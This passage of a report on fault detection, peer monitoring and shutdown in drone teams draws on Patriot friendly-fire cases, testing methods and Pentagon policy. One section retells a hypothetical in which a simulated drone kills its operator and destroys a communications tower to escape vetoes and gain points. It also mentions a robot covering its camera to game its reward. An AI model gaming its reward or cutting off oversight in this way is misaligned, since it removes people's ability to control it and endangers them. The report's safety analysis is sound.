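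Their simulation had 40 aircraft around a ground station, in three rings modelled on an ant colony. The innermost ring represented the chamber for larvae, the next the nest, and the outermost the foraging area, which reached 1,250 metres from the centre. Infected aircraft deliberately passed on the fault. The first strategy kept each aircraft in a ring according to its age, as ants separate jobs, and had foragers hand over what they had found at the edge of the nest. The second made aircraft in the two inner rings communicate every 4.5 seconds instead of every second and gave them a 90% chance of resisting an infectious message, compared with 20% for other aircraft.

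Both strategies greatly reduced the number of runs in which the whole team became infected. But when the inner aircraft communicated less, the team was worse at passing on its search results, because the same messages carry both the infection and the useful information.

The 90% resistance was an assumption, and much of the benefit may come from it. If an aircraft can catch the fault only when it communicates, its chance of infection is 80% each second without protection and 10% every 4.5 seconds with it. That makes the average risk 36 times lower, with a factor of 8 from the assumed resistance and 4.5 from less frequent communication. A real team would need a way to achieve that resistance, such as stricter checks on incoming messages, which would take time and computing power. But the separation into rings doesn't depend on knowing which members are infected, so it is useful while a team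 is still identifying them.

On the moor, the team could send its search results through one aircraft that accepts only short reports in a fixed format and never accepts software from a teammate. An infected aircraft could still send false reports, but it would be less able to take over the others.

### Stopping the whole swarm

If nobody can identify the aberrant member, or if all the members share a fault, the operator may want to stop the whole team. The Army's kill-all switch does this by crashing up to eight aircraft. That makes sense for a laboratory that would rather lose cheap test aircraft than let one escape, but in a larger team it would sacrifice many working members to stop one bad one.

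Disarming the whole team is a much less drastic response because the operator can reverse it. Meier says that Nemyx has a certified safety system that lets the operator arm and disarm the entire swarm at will, which the Forbes article calls an apparent first. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, makes a stronger claim in its summary of the article, saying that the system can instantly deactivate the whole swarm. The difference matters because a disarmed drone can still fly and may hit something, whereas a deactivated one might stop or fall. Neither account describes a trial of the shutdown.

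It is also unclear how well a shutdown would work on a large swarm. Janes reports that Auterion has demonstrated Nemyx with at least 20 aircraft, and that Meier says its design will support hundreds. At the Melbourne drone show, the pilot's order to hold position had little effect because the control station had lost contact with most of the drones. A fault that affects the whole group may also affect the link that carries the order to stop.

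Meier argues that links between the drones are hard to jam because the drones are much closer to one another than to the jammer. If a disarm order can travel over those links, a single drone in contact with the operator could pass it to the rest. But a captured drone might not pass it on, or might send a false order that lets the enemy disarm the whole swarm in the middle of an attack without capturing each drone.

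Meier also says that if all communication is lost, each drone will still try to hit its target. It can't then receive an order to disarm. Auterion could make the arming expire unless the operator renews it, but then jamming would stop the attack, and the software is meant to prevent that. A buyer has to choose between a drone that attacks after losing contact and one that is certain to stop.

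## What changes when team members carry weapons?

A search aircraft that develops a fault over the moor does little harm, but if aircraft 4 carried four missiles and chose its own targets, the same fault could kill people before the operator understood what was happening.

Operational risk combines the chance that a system in use does unintended harm with the severity of that harm. Arming team members mainly changes the severity. Paul Scharre argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that severity depends on features a designer can count before anything goes wrong.

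### Harm done before anyone can stop it

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It grows with the power of the weapon, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the distance the vehicle can travel and the time a person needs to intervene. It also depends on the kind of target, since a weapon that seeks people endangers civilians more than one that seeks radars.

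How quickly a person can intervene depends on how they control the weapon. Some weapons need approval before each shot. Others fire unless someone halts them, which takes as long as that person needs to notice the problem, understand it and get an order through. A third kind cannot be controlled after launch. Scharre warns that a halt button on a very fast weapon may be no more useful than a steering wheel in front of an inattentive passenger at motorway speed.

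He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same sensor. Both drones were hypothetical when he wrote.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | How long it can search | Damage if the sensor mistakes friends for enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The munition | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area |
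| Drone that asks for approval | A person, for each target | Hours | Probably one wrong target before the person stops approving |
| Drone that doesn't ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One wrong target for each missile it carries |

The last drone in the table can also return and be reused. People launch a Harpy, which can't return, only after deciding to strike. But a commander might well send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, and a mistake could then start the fighting.

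An armed vehicle can cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a disarmament researcher at the United Nations, with comparing it to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands, so everyone has to keep clear of it. For a team, this rules out the best means of diagnosis, a close look by a teammate. If aircraft 4 is armed and stops answering, the team could lose both aircraft by sending aircraft 5 to inspect it.

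### One faulty vehicle or twenty

Suppose an armed vehicle carries four missiles and has a flaw that makes it mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones. It fires as soon as the flaw takes effect, then once a minute. The operator needs two and a half minutes to notice and stop it, by which time it has fired three missiles.

If twenty identical vehicles meet the same trucks and one command stops them all, they fire 60 of their 80 missiles in that time. If the operator has to stop them one by one, at 20 seconds each, they fire 78, because only the first two vehicles still have a missile left when the order arrives.

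Suppose each vehicle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on any mission. The result depends on whether the vehicles fail separately or all at once.

| | Vehicles fail separately | All twenty share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with any wrong shots | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Missiles fired on such a mission | Nearly always 3 | 60 to 78 |
| Wrong shots per 1,000 missions, on average | 60 | 60 to 78 |

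The two teams cause similar harm on average, but 60 missiles within three minutes could destroy a friendly unit. A force that looked only at average harm could miss this difference in risk. The shared flaw is also harder to find in advance. A hundred trial missions would have an 86% chance of revealing at least one of the separate faults, but only about a 10% chance of revealing the shared flaw.

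Peer monitoring does little against such a common-cause failure, because each vehicle will find its teammates' shots correct.

Scharre contrasts this with human error. Soldiers make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. This is a fair point about people in general, but it is weaker for crews who have all learned the same drill.

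Stock exchanges have a partial remedy for machines that go wrong together. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that war has no referee to call a halt, so each force has to build its own circuit breakers. A team could, for instance, hold fire if more than three members shot within the same minute without a new order. In the example, this would limit the damage to about 20 missiles, one from each vehicle. But a real ambush would also make many members fire at once, and the rule would stop them firing while they were under attack.

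### What a person in the loop can and can't do

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve or stop each attack. On 17 April 1999, an American crew over Serbia was steering a bomb by its camera towards what they had been told was a mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre uses the case to separate three jobs the crew did at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the target was worth the harm, and acting as a fail-safe when the facts turned out to be different. He expects machines to take over the guiding much sooner than the other two.

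But a person may also fail to catch the mistake. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that teaming people with machines will not, by itself, prevent unintended harm.

Human supervision can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, which gets worse under time pressure. Operators also often have a poor picture of what the machine is doing and why. Pilots have crashed because they misunderstood what a correctly working autopilot was doing. A commander may also give up supervision on purpose, such as by ordering radio silence before a surprise attack. UNIDIR worries that the operator then becomes a scapegoat for a machine that nobody in that position could have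 understood or controlled.

UNIDIR also argues that backups can cause accidents. An extra safeguard adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and people take more risks when they expect something else to catch their mistakes. Peer monitoring is a backup, so the same argument applies to it. For example, an operator who knows that four teammates are watching aircraft 4 may stop watching it.

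UNIDIR based this mostly on accidents in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, since there were few autonomous weapons to study. Some organisations in similar fields, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, have fewer accidents than one would expect from the danger of the work. Researchers credit constant training and a preoccupation with what might go wrong. UNIDIR doubts that these habits will help as much when the machine works out of its operators' sight.

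One argument for automation is that it could prevent many errors people make. An example is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases. Its radars track friendly aircraft, and its software draws a no-fire zone around each one more reliably than a gunner could. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the sky around it is clear. The software and the person each help prevent mistakes the other is likely to make. Scharre supports this with an operator's description and gives no error rates, but the division of labour makes sense.

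Scharre and UNIDIR disagree less than they seem to. Scharre accepts that a person may not prevent the first wrong shot, and that a machine may even make fewer mistakes than a crew. But he claims that a person can usually stop an error from repeating many times. The use of the American Patriot missile system in 2003 tested both claims.

### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just started its descent from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

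The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the official British findings. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, a bomber coming down to land, as an anti-radiation missile because its flight path fitted the programmed description. That description was very broad because it was based on the many types of anti-radiation missile found around the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have.

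Patriot crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. This crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent a coded radio query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

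The crew had little information that might have made them doubt the symbol. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simple identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because of its poor connection to headquarters. Its equipment for the encrypted mode worked, but the Tornado's equipment did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

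American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the routes planners had chosen for returning aircraft. The British list seems more useful, because a power failure in one transponder shouldn't be enough to kill an aircrew.

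This misidentification began with a faulty team member. Like aircraft 2 on the moor, the Tornado flew as planned while a device that others relied on had failed. The crew had procedures for flying with a dead transponder but could not tell that theirs had failed.

A teammate could have told them. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the whole mission. If the other Tornado, a control aircraft or a ground station had asked for a reply after take-off and reported the silence, the crew could have followed the procedures. The commander who reviewed the findings recommended a check of this kind for every aircraft, along with a cockpit warning for all such failures. It is a strong case for peer monitoring because the check takes seconds and doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. (It isn't foolproof, though. A missile unit at the base regularly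 checked departing aircraft and logged no fault on this one.)

### Three stations agree on a missile

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew his F/A-18 Hornet back to its carrier from central Iraq. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in The Washington Post, reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. The agreement made all three stations "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

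Peer monitoring made things worse in this case, and how much worse depends on whether the stations' mistakes were independent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose, for simplicity, that a battery recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would then raise nine true alarms and about eight false ones, so a single report would be right only about half the time.

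A report from both stations would almost certainly be right if the second station's mistakes were independent of the first's, but the chance stays at about half if something about the flight or the shared software causes both to make the same mistake. The crews reasoned as if the mistakes were independent.

Scharre gives a different account, in which radio interference created a false missile track. An operator switched the battery from standby to ready without realising that it was set to fire automatically, and it launched a missile at a target that wasn't there. That missile's own radar may then have locked on to the nearby Hornet. The Defense Science Board noted that these incidents often left too little data to determine their exact causes, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

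The two explanations call for different checks, though another station's opinion of the label would not have helped in either case. If Central Command is right, the stations should have exchanged measurements as well as labels, because a jet flies far more slowly than a ballistic missile. Central Command did not explain how the operators missed the difference. If Scharre is right, the crew needed a radar far enough from the interference to show that the sky was empty, and a clear warning that "ready" meant "fire".

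False tracks were a problem. An article archived in the AI Incident Database describes the experience of Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery. The screens showed false targets as incoming ballistic missiles, and operators had to wonder whether they were real.

Riggs was also there for the reverse mistake, two days after the Tornado's loss. The pilot of an American F-16 found that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired at it. The missile destroyed a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody died. The pilot was, in a sense, monitoring a teammate. He correctly judged that the battery was behaving dangerously but mistook it for an enemy's. When the monitor carries weapons, a false alarm like this one can lead to an exchange of fire.

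### How the crews came to trust the screen

John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot's software misclassifying targets. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The crews' training and procedures didn't account for these errors. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units valued speed and trust in the system, and they practised set drills far more than judgement.

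Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the problem to much earlier decisions. Over 25 years, designers automated one function after another and left the crew whatever remained, without asking whether people could do those jobs. The Army also tended to give key positions to inexperienced soldiers. The person formally in charge had little to go on except the computer's label.

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in that war (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

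The record supports UNIDIR on the first shot, because a person approved the attack on the Tornado instead of preventing it. Scharre's claim about later shots holds up only partly. Commanders put the batteries on standby after the Tornado, and he is probably right that a Patriot nobody could halt could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. But the standby order didn't save the Hornet. The Defense Science Board and Hawley wanted operators to have more control over firing. That will help only if operators also have information that doesn't come from the software they are supposed to check.

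### Friend for foe, and foe for friend

Crews still make this kind of mistake with newer equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to a combination of problems, some systemic, at a time when repeated deployments had strained crews.

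Unmanned aircraft have the same problem with friendly air defences. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea after failing to identify it. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea. The error was the ship's, as the drone was working properly and, as far as anyone knows, behaving normally.

Losses in Ukraine are much larger and less certain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing around 10,000 drones a month. Operators on both sides complain that their own army's jammers bring down their drones, and that infantry shoot at any drone they hear because they can't tell whose it is. There is no reliable public count of drones lost to their own side. Most of them were probably healthy, so teammates that watched for faults would prevent few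 of these losses. Sharing the times and places of friendly jamming would prevent more.

Mistaking an enemy for a friend can be just as deadly. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Early reports, citing unnamed officials, said that an American drone was returning at about the same time and that the defenders may have confused the two. Later press reports said that a preliminary military assessment pointed instead to the attack drone flying too low for the base to detect. The mix-up is therefore possible but unproven, and retellings often omit this uncertainty.

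If the early reports were right, this was another identification error, and no American drone was aberrant. If the returning drone had kept reporting its position, the defenders might have noticed that two aircraft were approaching when only one was due. But if the attacker flew below radar coverage, they could not have counted it, and peer monitoring could have helped only if the returning drone's own sensors happened to be pointed at the attacker.

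Tower 22 also shows why a force can't prevent friendly fire like the Patriot's simply by being slower to shoot. Waiting whenever a contact might be a returning friendly aircraft would have saved the Tornado, but it would also give an attacker time to follow a friendly drone back to base.

### Members that really did go wrong

The public record contains fewer cases in which an armed machine itself misbehaved. In one of the worst, an automated anti-aircraft gun opened fire on its own side during a South African army exercise in October 2007, killing nine soldiers. Press accounts disagreed over whether a computer or a mechanical part had failed. The gun reportedly fired until its magazines were empty, so only its ammunition supply limited the harm. The neighbouring guns could hardly have helped, since nobody had time to act on a warning.

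The closest public example of a team dealing with a rogue member comes from Russia. On 5 October 2024, video from eastern Ukraine showed a jet shooting down another aircraft. The wreckage was from an S-70 Okhotnik, a large Russian combat drone designed to fly with crewed fighters. Analysts think its operators had lost control and a Russian pilot destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, but Russia has not confirmed this.

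If that reading is right, a human teammate both diagnosed the problem and decided how to respond, and he had a good reason to skip the milder responses because the drone was heading over enemy territory. The response still partly failed, because destroying a member in the air doesn't control where the wreckage lands, and this wreckage came down where Ukrainian forces could collect it.

Armed forces and manufacturers publish little about accidents in trials, so the best accounts come from journalists. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, an unmanned boat stalled and another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and fell back into the water. In a separate test, an unmanned boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that during another trial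 that year, more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and stopped. Anduril, which supplied the software, regards failures in testing as a normal part of development.

These boats were aberrant members in the ordinary sense, and no one had misidentified anything. A regular position and status message from the stalled boat might have prevented the collision, if the boat behind it treated a stopped teammate as an obstacle. Peer monitoring would have helped much less with the dozen boats that stopped together. The boats also failed in the safest way available, by stopping. That is fine in a test area, but it would leave an armed boat adrift for an enemy to collect.

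### A mistake that moves down the queue

Only outside reporting describes the colour-coded target queue of the Russian V2U drones, and no published test shows how well it works. In this queue, a drone takes over the target of one ahead of it that missed. But this rule is simple enough to work out what one error would do.

Suppose red is assigned to hit a command post, orange a radar, yellow a missile launcher, green a fuel truck and blue a supply truck. Red hits the command post, but orange has lost track of red in the smoke and assumes that red missed, so orange flies to the command post. Yellow notices that nobody is attacking the radar and moves up to it. Green then takes the launcher and blue takes the fuel truck. The team hits the command post twice and leaves the supply truck alone.

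Only orange made a mistake. The three drones behind it followed the rule, so a monitor that compared each drone with the one in front would find nothing wrong with them. If each follower has a 5% chance of making this error, a queue of five will go wrong in about 19% of its attacks.

A wasted warhead matters mainly to the Russian army. The same shift would be more serious if a commander had approved which drone would attack which target, for instance by assigning the fuel truck to green because green's approach avoids a village. Blue would then attack the truck from a direction nobody had approved.

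Losing sight of a teammate is poor evidence that it missed, because a drone that hits its target also disappears. The followers should look at the target instead. If the command post is burning, red has hit it. Alternatively, yellow could watch red as well as orange, and stay on the launcher if it saw red hit. Either check would stop the error after one drone. Peer monitoring could help this kind of team more than it could the Patriot batteries, because the drones view the same target from different places, and smoke that blocks one drone's view may not block the next one's.

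### The drone that didn't kill its operator

The most famous story about a rogue drone comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The drone never existed, but he described it as a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade a strike, which lost it points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers also deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

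Newspapers around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said he had described a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The reasoning behind the story is sound enough. If a drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites and its operator vetoes four, it gets 60 points by obeying and 100 by ignoring the vetoes. A learning system able to cut its link to the operator would therefore gain by doing so, unless its designers had dealt with that possibility. UNIDIR describes the same problem in a cleaning robot, which might cover its camera if it is rewarded for finding no mess.

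The story is evidence of a problem that designers should think about, but not of how often it occurs in military drones. It should not be counted as an identification error or as a case of an aberrant member. If a drone ever did behave this way, its teammates could raise an alarm without understanding its scoring system. Given a written rule against attacking friendly positions, they would flag the drone when it turned towards the tower.

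## How are such teams tested, and what do military rules require?

A written rule against attacking friendly positions is useful only if testers have checked that the team follows it. They can test a single vehicle in each of its possible states, but the number of combinations multiplies with each vehicle added to a team. If each of ten vehicles can be searching, following tracks, relaying messages, returning to base or out of contact, the team has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Flying each one for 20 minutes would take about 370 years, in one kind of terrain and weather and with no enemy. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather and five possible enemy actions would bring the total to about 586 million combinations.

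If the vehicles are interchangeable, the number falls sharply, to 1,001 combinations, because only the number of vehicles in each state matters. But they rarely are, because losing contact with a vehicle at the edge of the team is different from losing the one that relays everybody's messages. Vehicles with distinct roles are never interchangeable.

Testers therefore have to choose which runs to do, and one way is pairwise testing, in which every pair of vehicles is tested in every combination of their states at least once. For ten vehicles with five states each, this takes fewer than 50 runs. But any three vehicles have 125 joint states, so 50 runs can cover at most 40% of them. The runs might miss the case in which aircraft 2 is out of contact, aircraft 3 is returning to base and aircraft 4 is following tracks, which leaves three neighbouring strips empty.

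The order of events matters too, because different sequences can leave the vehicles in the same states. If aircraft 5 goes down and aircraft 4 then moves into its strip, aircraft 4 is helping. If aircraft 4 moves into the strip before aircraft 5 goes down, the two may have collided.

### When sound members make an unsound team

A team can show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that nobody programmed into any member, so testing each vehicle alone isn't enough, however thorough the tests. Suppose each aircraft on the moor heads for the nearest unsearched patch but turns away from any aircraft within 300 metres. Two aircraft could approach the same patch, turn away from each other, and then return because that patch is still the nearest. They might repeat this until their batteries ran low. Each rule is reasonable, and testing either aircraft alone would show no fault. The TACE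 watchdogs at Edwards intervened for a similar reason, when two healthy aircraft came too close while tracking the same vehicle.

Simulation allows far more runs. A computer could simulate all 9.8 million combinations in about 113 days if each took one second. But a simulator contains only the hazards its builders put in. The Melbourne drone show would have passed a simulated test that used the wind measured at ground level. Testers can mix real vehicles with simulated ones, as Martini and colleagues did with their four aircraft, but this adds some of the cost and delay of real flights.

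Showing that failures are rare takes many test runs. To be 95% confident that a team goes wrong on fewer than one mission in 1,000, a buyer would need to see about 3,000 missions in a row without a failure. At four missions a day, that takes about two years. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes, which may be on every mission for a team that learns in the field.

### From the 2010 roadmap to the 2025 guidebook

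The Pentagon's testers anticipated some of these problems. In 2010 Thomas Tenorio, an analyst who supported White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, presented a roadmap for testing unmanned autonomous systems. He labelled it an unofficial work in progress. Its three periods covered, in order, single vehicles on simple missions in simple surroundings, teams on moderately complex missions, and "collaborating" systems on complex missions.

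The roadmap lists similar jobs for each period. Testers would need to predict what a team will do, simulate its mission and surroundings, and measure what it can achieve. They would also test its protocols, which are the rules for exchanging messages, and its world models, which are the members' representations of their surroundings. World models matter a good deal for peer monitoring. If aircraft 1's model shows strip 4 as finished and aircraft 3's shows it as unfinished, the team has a fault even if all five aircraft are flying perfectly.

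The lists for the three periods are nearly identical, with "system" replaced by "team" and then by "collaboration", and do not show how the work gets harder. The dates differ between slides. Most put collaborating systems in the first half of the 2020s, but one set of charts has the third period running from 2026 to 2034. The later dates seem more accurate, since in 2026 Swarm Forge was asking for at least four aircraft in the air at once.

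The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is far more detailed. It advises government test teams but doesn't bind them. It covers machines that team with other machines and with people, in peacetime and in intense combat. The problems it lists include requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. "Stay in your strip unless you have a good reason to leave" would be a fair example, since a tester can't judge whether an aircraft complied without deciding what counts as a good reason.

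Still, the guidebook has no separate chapter on teams of machines. It sorts the specific difficulties under 13 headings, and the only one that mentions "teaming" covers people working with machines. Even for that kind of teaming, the Department of Defense concedes that its models and measures "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Emergent behaviour has no heading either. A tester worried about two aircraft circling the same patch would have to start with the sections on test coverage, on getting systems to work together, and on searching automatically for outliers.

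Runtime monitoring does have a section, under the name "runtime assurance". The TACE watchdog is an example. The software it monitors is too complicated to test fully, but testers can closely examine the watchdog and its fallback commands because they are small. The approach suits limits that one vehicle can check for itself, such as height and boundaries, but is less suited to team limits such as "two aircraft must not search the same strip", which no vehicle can check without information from another.

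The guidebook also recommends cognitive instrumentation, which records what the software perceived and decided as well as what the vehicle did. Testers could then find out whether aircraft 4 turned east because it had detected tyre tracks.

The biggest change since 2010 is in the guidance on when to test. The guidebook describes testing as a continuum from early simulation to use in service, with separate sections on continuous testing, systems that learn, missions that change and testing after acceptance. This approach is right for teams because their membership changes as vehicles break or new models arrive, so the team that a force operates in its third year may never have been tested as a team.

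Practice lags behind the Pentagon's guidelines. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, although a Pentagon memo from 2021 encourages real-time monitoring. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is much harder to add once the hardware is finished.

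### Working through aircraft 4

Since nobody can test every combination, safety engineers also look for dangerous ones by reasoning. One method in the guidebook, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers who ran the experiment with 27 versions of a program, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

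An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that lead to them. On the moor, these conditions might be ground marked as searched that no working camera has covered, two aircraft too close together, and an aircraft outside the search area. The analyst then draws a diagram of the chain of control and the information that comes back. The operator directs the team, the team's software assigns strips, each autopilot flies its aircraft, and position reports go back up the chain.

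In the third step of STPA, the analyst checks each command for four standard ways it could lead to harm. Suppose aircraft 5 can order aircraft 4 back to its strip through the watchdog on board.

| Possibility | What could happen on the moor |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | Aircraft 4 has a false position reading, so it drifts on and strip 4 goes unsearched |
| Aircraft 5 gives the order when it does harm | Aircraft 4 was following tracks to the missing vehicle and has to abandon them |
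| The order comes too early or too late | Aircraft 4 turns back just as aircraft 3 enters strip 4 to cover for it, and their paths cross |
| The order lasts too long or ends too soon | The watchdog keeps steering west after aircraft 4 is back in its strip, and pushes it into strip 3 |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might occur. Aircraft 5 might fail to give the order because it relies on the position that aircraft 4 broadcasts. So before a member judges a neighbour's position, it must have a measurement that doesn't come from that neighbour. The second row leads to another requirement, that aircraft 5 ask for a reason before it orders a return. The designers should decide how long it waits for an answer.

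The four possibilities deal with one command at a time. Andrew Kopeikin, Leveson and Natasha Neogi have extended the method to teams by looking for unsafe *combinations* of commands. If aircraft 4 leaves, either aircraft 3 or aircraft 5 could sensibly take over strip 4. If both do, they may collide, and if each leaves it to the other, the strip goes unsearched. Tests of single vehicles miss this kind of failure, but an analyst can find it on paper before anyone has built the team.

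STPA gives no probabilities, though. It can show that an order might come too late, but not how often this will happen. It also depends on the diagram, so an analyst who leaves out the radio relay between aircraft will not find the accidents that begin there.

An assurance case, another method in the guidebook, combines the reasoning and the test results. It starts with a claim, such as "no aircraft will leave the search area for more than a minute", and breaks it into smaller claims that each need evidence. Suppose the boundary rule fails on 1% of missions, teammates miss 10% of those failures, and the watchdog fails to act on 10% of the ones they miss. If the three safeguards are independent, an aircraft escapes on one mission in 10,000. But if half of the boundary failures come from a faked satellite signal that also defeats the teammates' checks and the watchdog, an aircraft escapes on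 about one mission in 200. The argument has the same structure in both cases, even though escapes are 50 times more frequent in the second. A reviewer of a team's assurance case should therefore spend most of the time on what the safeguards have in common.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy for armed teams is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each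 shot.

Much of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 concerns "unintended engagements". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines these as uses of force that damage "persons or objects that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition also covers more harm to bystanders than the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows. The failures that lead to such engagements may be caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys, a compromised supply chain or situations that nobody anticipated. A healthy aircraft misled by a faulty teammate would presumably count as an unanticipated situation.

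The definition fits a single weapon better than a team, because an attack by the wrong member doesn't in itself count as an unintended engagement. In the queue of attack drones, blue moved up and hit the fuel truck that the commander had assigned to green. The truck was an intended target, so the engagement was unintended only if blue's approach caused unacceptable harm, for instance in the village that green's route avoided.

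The directive is stricter about ending an engagement. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues. If aircraft 4 were armed and crossed its boundary, it would have to do one or the other, but it could detect the crossing only if its position reading were accurate enough. If its satellite receiver were off by two kilometres, the reading could still place it inside its area, and it would go on attacking. The directive doesn't make any teammate responsible for correcting it.

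The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of them once before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as defending a crewed base against a sudden attack. It also requires realistic testing, and new tests after changes to a system. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. He added that it doesn't cover early scientific and technical research.

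The closest US policy comes to peer monitoring is a principle for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and included in the 2023 directive. Under this principle, designers should build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off if they misbehave. More than 50 states have endorsed a non-binding declaration with similar language. Neither document requires members of a team to monitor one another, so a watchdog, an operator or a ground station could do the detecting instead.

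### A rule under revision

The directive was due to change in 2026. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline fell on 3 September. By December no updated version seems to have appeared in public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. (The Pentagon could have circulated a new version internally.)

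A dispute about the update, over what counts as an autonomous weapon, matters a good deal for teams. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what the term means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a wider definition that counts the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. Suppose a scout finds a target, a second aircraft confirms it and a third fires. Officials who count only the third aircraft as the weapon may conclude that it only attacks what others have chosen, but if they count the whole chain, they have to ask whether any person chose the target. The wider definition seems much better for teams because it includes the messages between members in the review.

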